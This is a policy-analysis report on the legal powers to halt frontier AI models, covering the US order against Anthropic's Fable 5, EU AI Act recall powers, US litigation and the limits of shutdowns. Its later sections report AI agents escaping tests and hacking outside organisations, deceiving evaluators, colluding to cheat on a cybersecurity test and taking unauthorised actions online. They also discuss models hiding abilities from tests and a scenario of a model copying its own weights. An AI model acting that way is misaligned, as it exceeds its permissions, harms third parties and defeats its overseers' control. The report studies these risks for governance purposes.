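Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Soon after Fable 5 returned, some users complained of tighter limits on coding tasks and said that it was refusing basic questions about biology.

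According to Anthropic's own tests, the new classifier blocks something that several other models will do, so its security benefit is small unless it also stops more dangerous variations of the technique. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* predicts that the change will make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive work, which its safeguards were already obstructing before the order.

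Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It promised to provide staff to work alongside the testers, supply computing power for government research, and report significant jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic had already been letting the government test models before release for nearly two years. The promises are voluntary, and the company asked for legal rules that would apply equally to its competitors.

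### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute had shown that companies and officials had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes to score each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
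| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

Amazon's finding would score low on the first two criteria if Anthropic's description is correct. Its scores on the other two are less certain, because a technique that resembles ordinary defensive work might be easy to find and use. The scale at least separates questions that officials and the company had been arguing about together.

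The first criterion also incorporates Anthropic's position in the June argument, since a jailbreak scores low whenever weaker models can do the same thing. An official who takes the capability-based view would not accept that. The proposal does not settle who assigns the scores, and a company scoring jailbreaks of its own product has a reason to be lenient. For the worst class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures immediately but does not commit to withdrawing the model.

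The proposal would be more useful to governments if it tied each score to a consequence, such as setting a deadline for repairs or temporarily restricting access to vetted users. Officials could then have asked Anthropic on 12 June for a repair within days, and the company would have known what would happen if it refused.

### OpenAI's next release

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. It released the model more widely in July. Perez notes that OpenAI complied under protest and that the arrangement rested on voluntary agreements. OpenAI received no letter threatening prosecution, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best model offline within a day.

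Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for companies to show frontier models to the government up to 30 days before release. The relevant part states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval, and the executive order gave the government no legal basis for halting Fable 5. Yet when a congressman asked how officials could get the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

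A person quoted by Axios on the weekend of the shutdown had already called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". That seems a fair description of the incentives. Companies can still legally release a model without showing it to anyone first, but those with a model at the level of Mythos now have a strong reason not to. This may have been the order's most important effect on safety, since testing before release can catch problems that a shutdown three days after release cannot. It also lets officials exert a good deal of influence over companies without explaining their decisions.

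On 3 August, five senators sent the administration the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which contains nine questions about this arrangement. They asked which standards and legal powers the administration would use, who would decide, how a company could respond or appeal, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also asked what authority officials had for changes they requested informally while a company faced possible export controls.

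The senators supported action against dangerous models, but they feared that unpredictable interventions would push customers towards Chinese ones. As evidence, they noted that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. The price could have risen for other reasons, and investors' hopes do not show that any customer switched. The senators' worry is more convincing than their evidence, because a business that builds on a model needs to know that it will stay available.

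Republicans also criticized the process. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. At the July hearing, Texas Republican Keith Self questioned whether Congress should fund more enforcement before it had examined the bureau's policies. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation meant more national security.

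### What users lost

Losing Fable 5 made little measurable difference to software developers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compares 297 GitHub developers who used the model during its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Like most studies of Italy's ChatGPT suspension, it uses a difference-in-differences design. Its main measure is the share of pull requests, or proposed code changes, merged within seven days.

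| Period (2026) | Share of the 297 developers' pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| First three days after release | 82.3% |
| Suspension | 0.9% |
| 2 to 15 July, after the return | 26.9% |

The developers mostly moved to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on a well-known coding test. Their merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 than during the suspension, but the margin of error runs from a drop of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.3, so access to Fable 5 may have had no effect. The developers did not slow down during the suspension, when they opened 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before the release and 5.2 after the suspension.

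Merge rates are a weak measure of whether a model is better. Before Fable 5 came out, these developers already got almost 93 percent of their pull requests merged within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the study, authors had merged 95 percent themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. Hua could not measure time saved or whether people postponed their hardest problems until Fable 5 returned. Three days is also a short time to learn what a new model can do.

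Even so, the study is good evidence that the halt did not disrupt ordinary coding much. Anthropic's customers could select another model in the same menu, while the Italian developers who lost ChatGPT in 2023 had to find another company's product or a way around the block. An emergency halt disrupts users far less when it removes the newest version of a system and leaves the previous one running.

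The low figure after the return is harder to interpret because the data cannot separate several possible explanations. Many developers may have found Opus 4.8 good enough, or disliked the extra refusals. Anthropic also released a new model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June and limited how much subscribers could use Fable 5 before paying extra.

Nobody has published a similar study of the defenders who used Mythos 5. They had a stronger claim that the order harmed them, because Anthropic had given them the model specifically to find dangerous flaws before attackers did, and they lost it for two weeks over a fault in Fable 5's safeguards. Any flaw they would have found in that time stayed open longer. There is no public evidence that anyone had used Amazon's technique in an attack, so the order may well have prevented none. A count of the vulnerabilities that Mythos 5's users reported in the weeks before,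 during and after the suspension would show part of the harm to defenders, and Anthropic's partners presumably have the records.

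## Legal powers to stop a frontier model in Europe and the United States

Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had explicit powers to take a general-purpose AI model off the European market. No American authority has a power written for that purpose. The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 only by treating access to a chatbot as an export. Most others who want a model stopped in the United States have to persuade a judge.

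### From a request for documents to a recall

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", dangers serious enough to matter across the EU. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land (2026).

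Article 91 of the Act lets the European Commission demand a provider's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, run its own tests on a model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Before August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for such access. A Commission spokesperson quoted by IAPP said that once the powers began, it would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Anthropic's Mythos.

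The tests can be very intrusive. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers do. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, objected to this power in the draft because companies need logs to keep a model secure. The worry is reasonable, since someone who stole a tester's password might leave no trace.

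Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider limit a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its tests have raised a serious and substantiated concern. The text sets no such condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The drafters are very unlikely to have meant the harsher measure to be easier to justify, and a court would probably expect strong evidence for a recall.

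A provider can try to avoid a recall by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make those commitments binding and end the matter, much as the Irish High Court case against X ended with an undertaking.

If a provider refuses a request under Article 93, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk at most €600 million, so if it earned more than that from Europeans, it might prefer to keep the model on sale and argue in court. Anthropic, which also faced criminal penalties, had both its models offline within five hours of the American letter.

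In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers, including recall, for cases where talks are not enough.

### An interim route on uncertain ground

The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models contain no fast procedure. The Commission added one in its implementing regulation, which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 5(3) of the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. It can do so only if there is an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

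Danger alone is therefore not enough, and a provider that had properly assessed and reduced the risks would have a good defence even if its model turned out to be dangerous. But once the Commission has issued an interim order, nothing in Article 5(3) limits how long it lasts, whereas an urgent national order under Article 66 of the GDPR expires after three months at most.

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete Article 5(3) from the draft. It argued that EU law allows interim measures only against AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, not against the models inside them. An implementing regulation cannot create powers that are missing from the law it implements. Article 101 authorises the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may lead to a fine, and removing a model from the market does not appear to be either.

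The Commission can answer that the regulation only clarifies when it can use its existing power to restrict a model under Article 93. But Article 93 lets the Commission request a restriction, not order one as Article 5(3) does. This gives the trade association a serious argument, which the first company to receive an interim order will probably use.

CCIA Europe's complaint that providers get no right to be heard is weaker. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a provision that gives model providers the same procedural rights as companies under the EU's general law on market surveillance. That law requires an authority to give its reasons and normally to hear the company first, allowing at least ten working days. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act at once but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. By comparison, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave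 no reasons.

The interim power has two other gaps. Article 101 lists the conduct that can lead to a fine, including refusing a measure requested under Article 93, but it does not mention disobeying an interim order, so a company could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for that alone. Article 5(3) also applies only before a formal case opens. On a literal reading, the Commission can no longer use this faster power once it starts proceedings and has to use Article 93 instead.

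A company could ask the EU's General Court to annul an interim order and to suspend it in the meantime. The order would stay in force until the court suspended it, so a model could be off the market before any judge had looked at the evidence.

### The agent hacks and the research exemption

The first test of these powers involves AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. On 31 July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during testing. The European Commission was already talking to both companies that day (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

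Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

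On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. This had not changed by 6 December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the plans. Four months after receiving its powers, the Commission had therefore used only the first of them.

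Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during tests. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company has developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this exception is narrow and does not cover everything a company runs internally. This seems right, because a company that tests a model it hopes to sell has more than one purpose.

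Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act is a bigger obstacle for the Commission because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market. If the escaped agents ran on unreleased models, the Act may not cover the tests themselves.

But the Act also requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's "development", not just from its sale or use. That word would mean little if the Commission could never examine what happens before release. The Commission could reconcile the two provisions by leaving individual experiments alone but asking whether a company that already sells such models has adequate procedures for containing them. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the plans think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is close to this reading.

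Even if the Commission wins this argument, a recall would be an odd remedy. It would take a product away from customers because of how the company tests other models, and the tests could continue in California. Binding commitments on containment would address the problem more directly.

American trade policy could also make the Commission more cautious. The Next Web reported in August that President Trump had threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law. Taking a leading American model off the European market would provoke the US much more than a fine, so the Commission would need to be very sure of its evidence.

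European privacy regulators can still act too. OpenAI now has a recognised Irish establishment, so the Irish regulator could ask the High Court for an urgent order against the company, as it did with X. But the regulator would have to find a fault in how OpenAI handles personal data, which has little to do with cyberattacks by agents.

### One account in San Francisco

American judges can order a halt without an AI-specific law, but only if someone brings a case. In April 2026 a woman asked a California state court to keep her ex-boyfriend off ChatGPT. She said the chatbot had fed his delusions about her, encouraged him to send death threats and produced false clinical reports portraying her as abusive, which he sent to her family and colleagues.

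According to her complaint, OpenAI's automated system had deactivated his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons". The next day, a human reviewer decided this was a mistake and restored the account. Police arrested the man in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and he was later released from a mental health facility. The woman said she was in immediate danger.

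OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, but the woman says in her complaint that she had already reported the abuse to the company. She sued on 9 April. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Kahn also gave OpenAI until 17 April to hand the man's chat logs to the woman's lawyers. It is unclear whether the court extended the lock in May.

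This request fits the test for interim relief well. Money could not repair the harm if the man attacked her. The order placed almost no burden on OpenAI, because it had already locked the account and no other customer was affected. California courts also use a sliding scale, so a claimant who stands to lose a lot can succeed with a somewhat weaker legal case. Kahn did not have to decide whether ChatGPT was a defective product or whether OpenAI was responsible for the man's behaviour.

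The man lost access to a service, but he could have opened another account or used a different chatbot. The order's more lasting value may be in the chat logs, which could show what he was planning and what OpenAI's reviewer had seen.

### Florida's request to stop new models

On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable. It relies on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance. It claims that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use the chatbot.

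Uthmeier tried to keep the case in state court by disclaiming any federal claim in the complaint and citing federal laws only as evidence of public policy. OpenAI moved it to federal court anyway, because the complaint referred to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law on collecting data from children under 13. The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

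On 10 July Florida asked Cannon to send the case back to state court and make OpenAI pay the state's costs. The state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt at delay, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026) from Mealey's, a legal news service. The federal court agreed that it had no jurisdiction, Mealey's reported on 10 September in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). By then the dispute over where to hear the case had taken up most of the summer.

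Uthmeier filed a motion for a temporary injunction on 28 September, 119 days after suing. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what it asks for:

- no development of new models without independent safety guardrails
- no access to ChatGPT for minors in Florida
- no collection of data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
- no misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
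- limits on its human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and on prolonging conversations

The motion cites the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempts to hack US government websites. According to Sutton's account of the motion in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI was sometimes unaware of what its systems were doing. These incidents happened or came to light after the June complaint, which is mostly about marketing and harm to users.

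Digital Policy Alert (2026) still listed the motion as under deliberation in mid-November, seven weeks after Uthmeier filed it. No ruling seems to have followed.

### Whether Florida meets the test

Florida courts apply much the same test for interim relief as federal courts, but they have sometimes presumed irreparable harm when the government enforces its own laws, which would help Uthmeier. He would find it harder to connect the alleged breach with the proposed remedy.

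If OpenAI misled Floridians about safety, the natural remedy is an order to stop the misleading statements. The agent hacks may prove that the statements were false, but a marketing law does not let the state decide what research OpenAI may do. The U.S. Supreme Court objected to a similar mismatch between violation and remedy in the Navy sonar case, where the claimants wanted exercises stopped because the Navy had not prepared an environmental impact statement. The nuisance claim is a better argument for Uthmeier because it concerns danger rather than advertising, but he would still have to show how developing a model in California harms the public in Florida.

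"Independent safety guardrails" is also too vague for an injunction, because OpenAI must know what would put it in contempt. A workable order would need to specify who tests the models, which dangers they test for and what result counts as a pass. The judge would then have to supervise frontier AI research. After 13 years of dealing with Idaho's disability budgets, a much simpler subject, a federal judge concluded that courts are not at their best in that kind of role.

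The motion replies that OpenAI has already agreed, saying the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Altman's public support for slowing down makes this good rhetoric, but it is a weak legal argument, because a company can sincerely want rules that bind all its competitors and still oppose an order that stops only itself.

The request to keep minors off ChatGPT has a much better chance, and the judge can grant it while refusing the rest. It concerns users in Florida and is closely related to the complaint that OpenAI told parents the product was safe for teenagers. But a total ban would also cut off a 17-year-old who uses it for homework, and OpenAI could object on free-speech grounds. The court could instead order age checks and parental consent, which would resemble what the Garante obtained in Italy.

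### State laws that stop at fines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the state's main law on frontier models. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives no official the power to approve a release or stop one.

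An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down completely and by letting the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

New York removed a similar power from its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments replaced the ban with duties much like California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

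These laws could still contribute to a halt, because a company's incident report might give an attorney general the evidence for an injunction under an older law, such as the consumer law Florida is using. But the reports go to officials who cannot act on them directly, whereas the California DMV could suspend Cruise's permits by email.

Nor does the federal executive order of June 2026 fill the gap, because its testing scheme is voluntary.

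### The Pentagon's designation in court

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 to keep the company's products out of military contracts. The designation did not shut down any model, but it is the best available evidence of how American judges treat a national security measure against an AI developer, because the government lifted its order against Fable 5 when the lawsuit over it had hardly begun.

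Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It sued in two courts in March 2026 because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction. She found that the government was probably punishing the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had probably not followed the procedure the law required.

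The federal appeals court in Washington, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the second statute while it considered the case. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its technology during an armed conflict. It also agreed to hear the case quickly.

The two decisions are compatible, since they concerned different laws and neither was final. They suggest that a company can win quickly if officials have left a public record of hostility or skipped a required step, but will have much more trouble if the judge has to weigh its lost revenue against a military need.

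A company challenging an export-control letter would start from a weaker position because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. The company could still argue that the letter violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute. Anthropic might have had a retaliation claim over Fable 5 too, since Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, but it chose to negotiate and had the model back in 19 days. A preliminary injunction would probably not have come much sooner.

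### Evidence, speed and review

| Power | Evidence needed | Speed | Scope | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's interim order | An apparent breach of the AI Act and an urgent risk of serious damage | Possibly days; no known use | A model on the EU market | EU courts, usually after the order takes effect |
| Commission's request for restriction or recall | Enough to show it is "necessary and appropriate" | Probably months | A model on the EU market | EU courts |
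| US export-control letter | None made public in the Fable 5 case | Less than a day after Amazon's report | Foreigners on paper, everyone in practice | Very limited |
| US court injunction | A probable breach and probable irreparable harm | Four days for one account; Florida's motion undecided after seven weeks | Whatever the breach justifies | Appeal to a higher court |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A breach of duties such as publishing and reporting | No power to halt | None | State courts, over fines |

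Suppose Amazon had taken its report on Fable 5 to the European Commission, with the Commission's present powers in force. To issue an interim order, the Commission would have needed signs that Anthropic had broken the Act, most likely by failing to reduce a systemic risk. A working jailbreak alone would not have been enough. Anthropic could have pointed to its testing before release and its finding that weaker models could do the same thing. The Commission would probably have asked for documents first, and Fable 5 would have stayed online while officials read them.

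That would have been the better outcome if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, but if it was wrong, attackers would have had weeks to use the model. The Commission could reduce this risk by deciding before an emergency what evidence would justify an interim order and how long the order could last.

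## Frontier risks that a legal order may not reach

The US government had Fable 5 offline about a day after Amazon's warning. This was close to the easiest possible case, because Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled. A halt prevents harm only if five conditions hold:

1. Someone detects the danger.
2. One identifiable party controls the system.
3. That party can switch it off.
4. The harm is slower than the order.
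5. No equal substitute is at hand.

The case against relying on halts for frontier models is that more capable models make each condition less likely to hold, and a halt can fail if even one does not hold. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold in about a third of emergencies. The real odds may be better, because a company that monitors its models well is also more likely to be able to switch them off. A halt can also be useful when a condition only partly holds.

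### Who would notice

Anyone on X could see the images Grok posted in January 2026, but a model that sabotages its developer's research or hides an ability during a test leaves no public trace. Officials then depend on what the developer finds and reports to them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, so their reassurance will weaken as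 the models become more capable.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

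Companies have also missed problems for long periods. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which led it to revise its earlier rating of chemical and biological risks. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that a group of models was cheating together on a cybersecurity test. If a developer misses a fault, no authority can halt the system over it unless someone else finds it.

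Outsiders sometimes find a way past a released model's safeguards, as Amazon did with Fable 5 within about two days of its release. For models that outsiders cannot use, the main proposal is to place independent evaluators inside the companies. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, and that it could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

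Dario Amodei has compared evaluators such as METR to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The objection is fair, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

METR had wider access for its next reports. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR could publish its main conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators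 found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. An official who wanted to justify a halt would need that evidence.

### Open weights and stolen copies

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. A court can order the developer to take down the files and hosting companies to stop offering the model, but it cannot find every private hard disk. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett adds that a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few.

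The lag between open models and the best closed ones therefore matters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at four months for general ability, as of May 2026, and at six to seven months for cybersecurity, as of October. Epoch AI compares the gap in general ability to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers cannot easily train a model on questions they have not seen.

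If open models' lag in cybersecurity holds, they could match Fable 5's June 2026 abilities around the end of 2026. Halting one closed model would then have delayed wide access to those abilities by about half a year at most, assuming no rival company released an equal model sooner. The delay has some value, because software makers can use the closed model to repair flaws before an equally capable open one is available to everyone.

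Some dangerous AI abilities are already out of reach of any legal order. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. An order against Z.ai could delay its next model but could not remove this ability from people who have downloaded the current one.

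The best time to halt an open model is before publication, while the developer still holds every copy. But officials would then have to detect the danger without help from outside users, and a court in Paris or San Francisco has little power over a developer in Beijing.

A stolen copy of a closed model causes the same problem, except that the authorities may not know who has it. The developer can still shut down its own service, but that would cut off paying customers while the thief kept the model. The main reply is that companies can make theft difficult. Anthropic's report treats protecting model weights as a separate safeguard from its monitoring of what models do.

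### Agents at work before release

Developers use models internally before they sell them. In mid-July 2026, for example, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally. Taking a public service offline does not stop a developer from using such a model.

The intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 showed that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported further cases on 5 August, including an agent that broke into a real website. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British government evaluation also found that agents using both companies' models took unauthorised actions online.

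An agent that enters someone else's computer normally still runs on its developer's machines, so the developer can stop it by ending the test. The difficulty is noticing the problem in time. A legal order could help if the developer refused to end the test, although lawyers disagree about how far the EU's AI Act covers tests of unreleased models.

A model that had copied its own weights to another company's servers would be much harder to halt. An order to the developer would achieve little, and officials would first have to find out which cloud provider was running the copy. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this scenario to show what a government should work out in advance, including who would detect the copy, which agency would take charge and what law would let that agency shut down rented computers.

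METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk of such "rogue deployments" inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily, so officials could not learn anything from the assessment about a developer that refused to let evaluators in.

### A one-day halt against three kinds of harm

Suppose that a halt takes effect one day after someone detects the harm and then stops all further harm. Without a halt, the harm would be complete after an hour, 30 days or five years. The table shows the share of the total harm that the halt prevents in each case.

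| How the harm develops | Detected at once | Detected after 10 days | Detected after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete within an hour | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spread evenly over 30 days | 97% | 63% | 0% |
| Doubling every three days for 30 days | More than 99.9% | 99% | 0% |
| Spread evenly over five years | 99.9% | 99% | 80% |

A faster order would help only with the one-hour harm, and even the June order was far too slow for that. For the 30-day harms, detection matters more than the speed of the order. A halt after 11 days prevents almost all of a harm that keeps doubling, because most of the damage comes near the end. But officials would have to act while the damage still looked small and their evidence was weakest.

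When a harm builds slowly, a halt that takes a month is hardly worse than one that takes a day. The difficulty is proving that the system causes the harm. Robodebt issued false debts for more than four years, although the arithmetic was simple. Harm would be harder to prove if a model gradually made people worse at their jobs or misled them about politics, because researchers would have to separate its effect from everything else that changed over the same period.

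Another assumption behind the table is that the harm stops when the model does. A halt would not stop a program that the model had already written to attack computers, or remove a biological threat that someone had already built with the model's help.

Officials can sometimes act before the harm begins, as they may have done in June. Automatic safeguards can also react within seconds. For a harm that would take an hour, the only useful order is one that requires the company to install such safeguards beforehand.

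### Hospitals, banks and defenders

A halt contains a danger best when users have no equal substitute, but that is also when it most harms people who used the system properly. Most developers who lost Fable 5 could continue with an older model, but a hospital that has built its work around a single model might not be able to.

If a hospital used a model only to draft letters, a sudden halt would mean a few days of extra typing. If the model checked drug doses, the hospital would need staff who could still check them by hand. A bank that lost its fraud detection might have to block legitimate payments or let fraudulent ones through. Security teams would lose a tool that attackers might still have as a stolen or open copy.

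The more users depend on a model, the sooner the cost of halting it exceeds the benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5 percent chance of an attack costing $2 billion, and that a halt would prevent half of the damage. The expected benefit is $50 million. If the halt costs users $1 million a day, it is worthwhile for up to 50 days. If they depend on the model more heavily and the halt costs them $20 million a day, the limit is two and a half days.

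Officials may become less willing to use a stop power as more people rely on a model. Barnett lists this growing dependence as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and thinks it would be difficult to reverse. A company could encourage dependence to make a halt less likely.

Regulators could reduce the disruption from a halt by leaving an older version running or by exempting hospitals and other vetted users. They could also require important users to practise working without the model. None of these measures would help much if the older version had the same fault, or if the vetted users were the ones exposed to it.

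### Plans and reports before an emergency

Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments should plan around the capabilities they will need, such as containing a model or mobilising agencies, because nobody can predict which AI emergency will come. They point to Britain's pandemic planners, who concentrated on influenza and did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

In a pilot, researchers rated 13 of 65 government capabilities against a range of scenarios. Most of the 13 would not be usable in time without specific preparation. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, up to 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail. At most two people rated each capability, and the researchers treat the results as illustrative. Still, the pilot supports the view that a legal power to stop a model is only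 one of several things a government needs.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a safety engineering method that traces how a failure of control could lead to a loss. It suggests that AI companies give the resulting loss scenarios to governments, which could use them in response plans and practice exercises.

Another approach is to agree on triggers in advance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes that developers announce which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do when a model reaches each threshold. The proposal builds on China's Emergency Response Law, which already covers prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Officials argued with Anthropic about standards in June, and agreed triggers would save officials from having that argument during an emergency.

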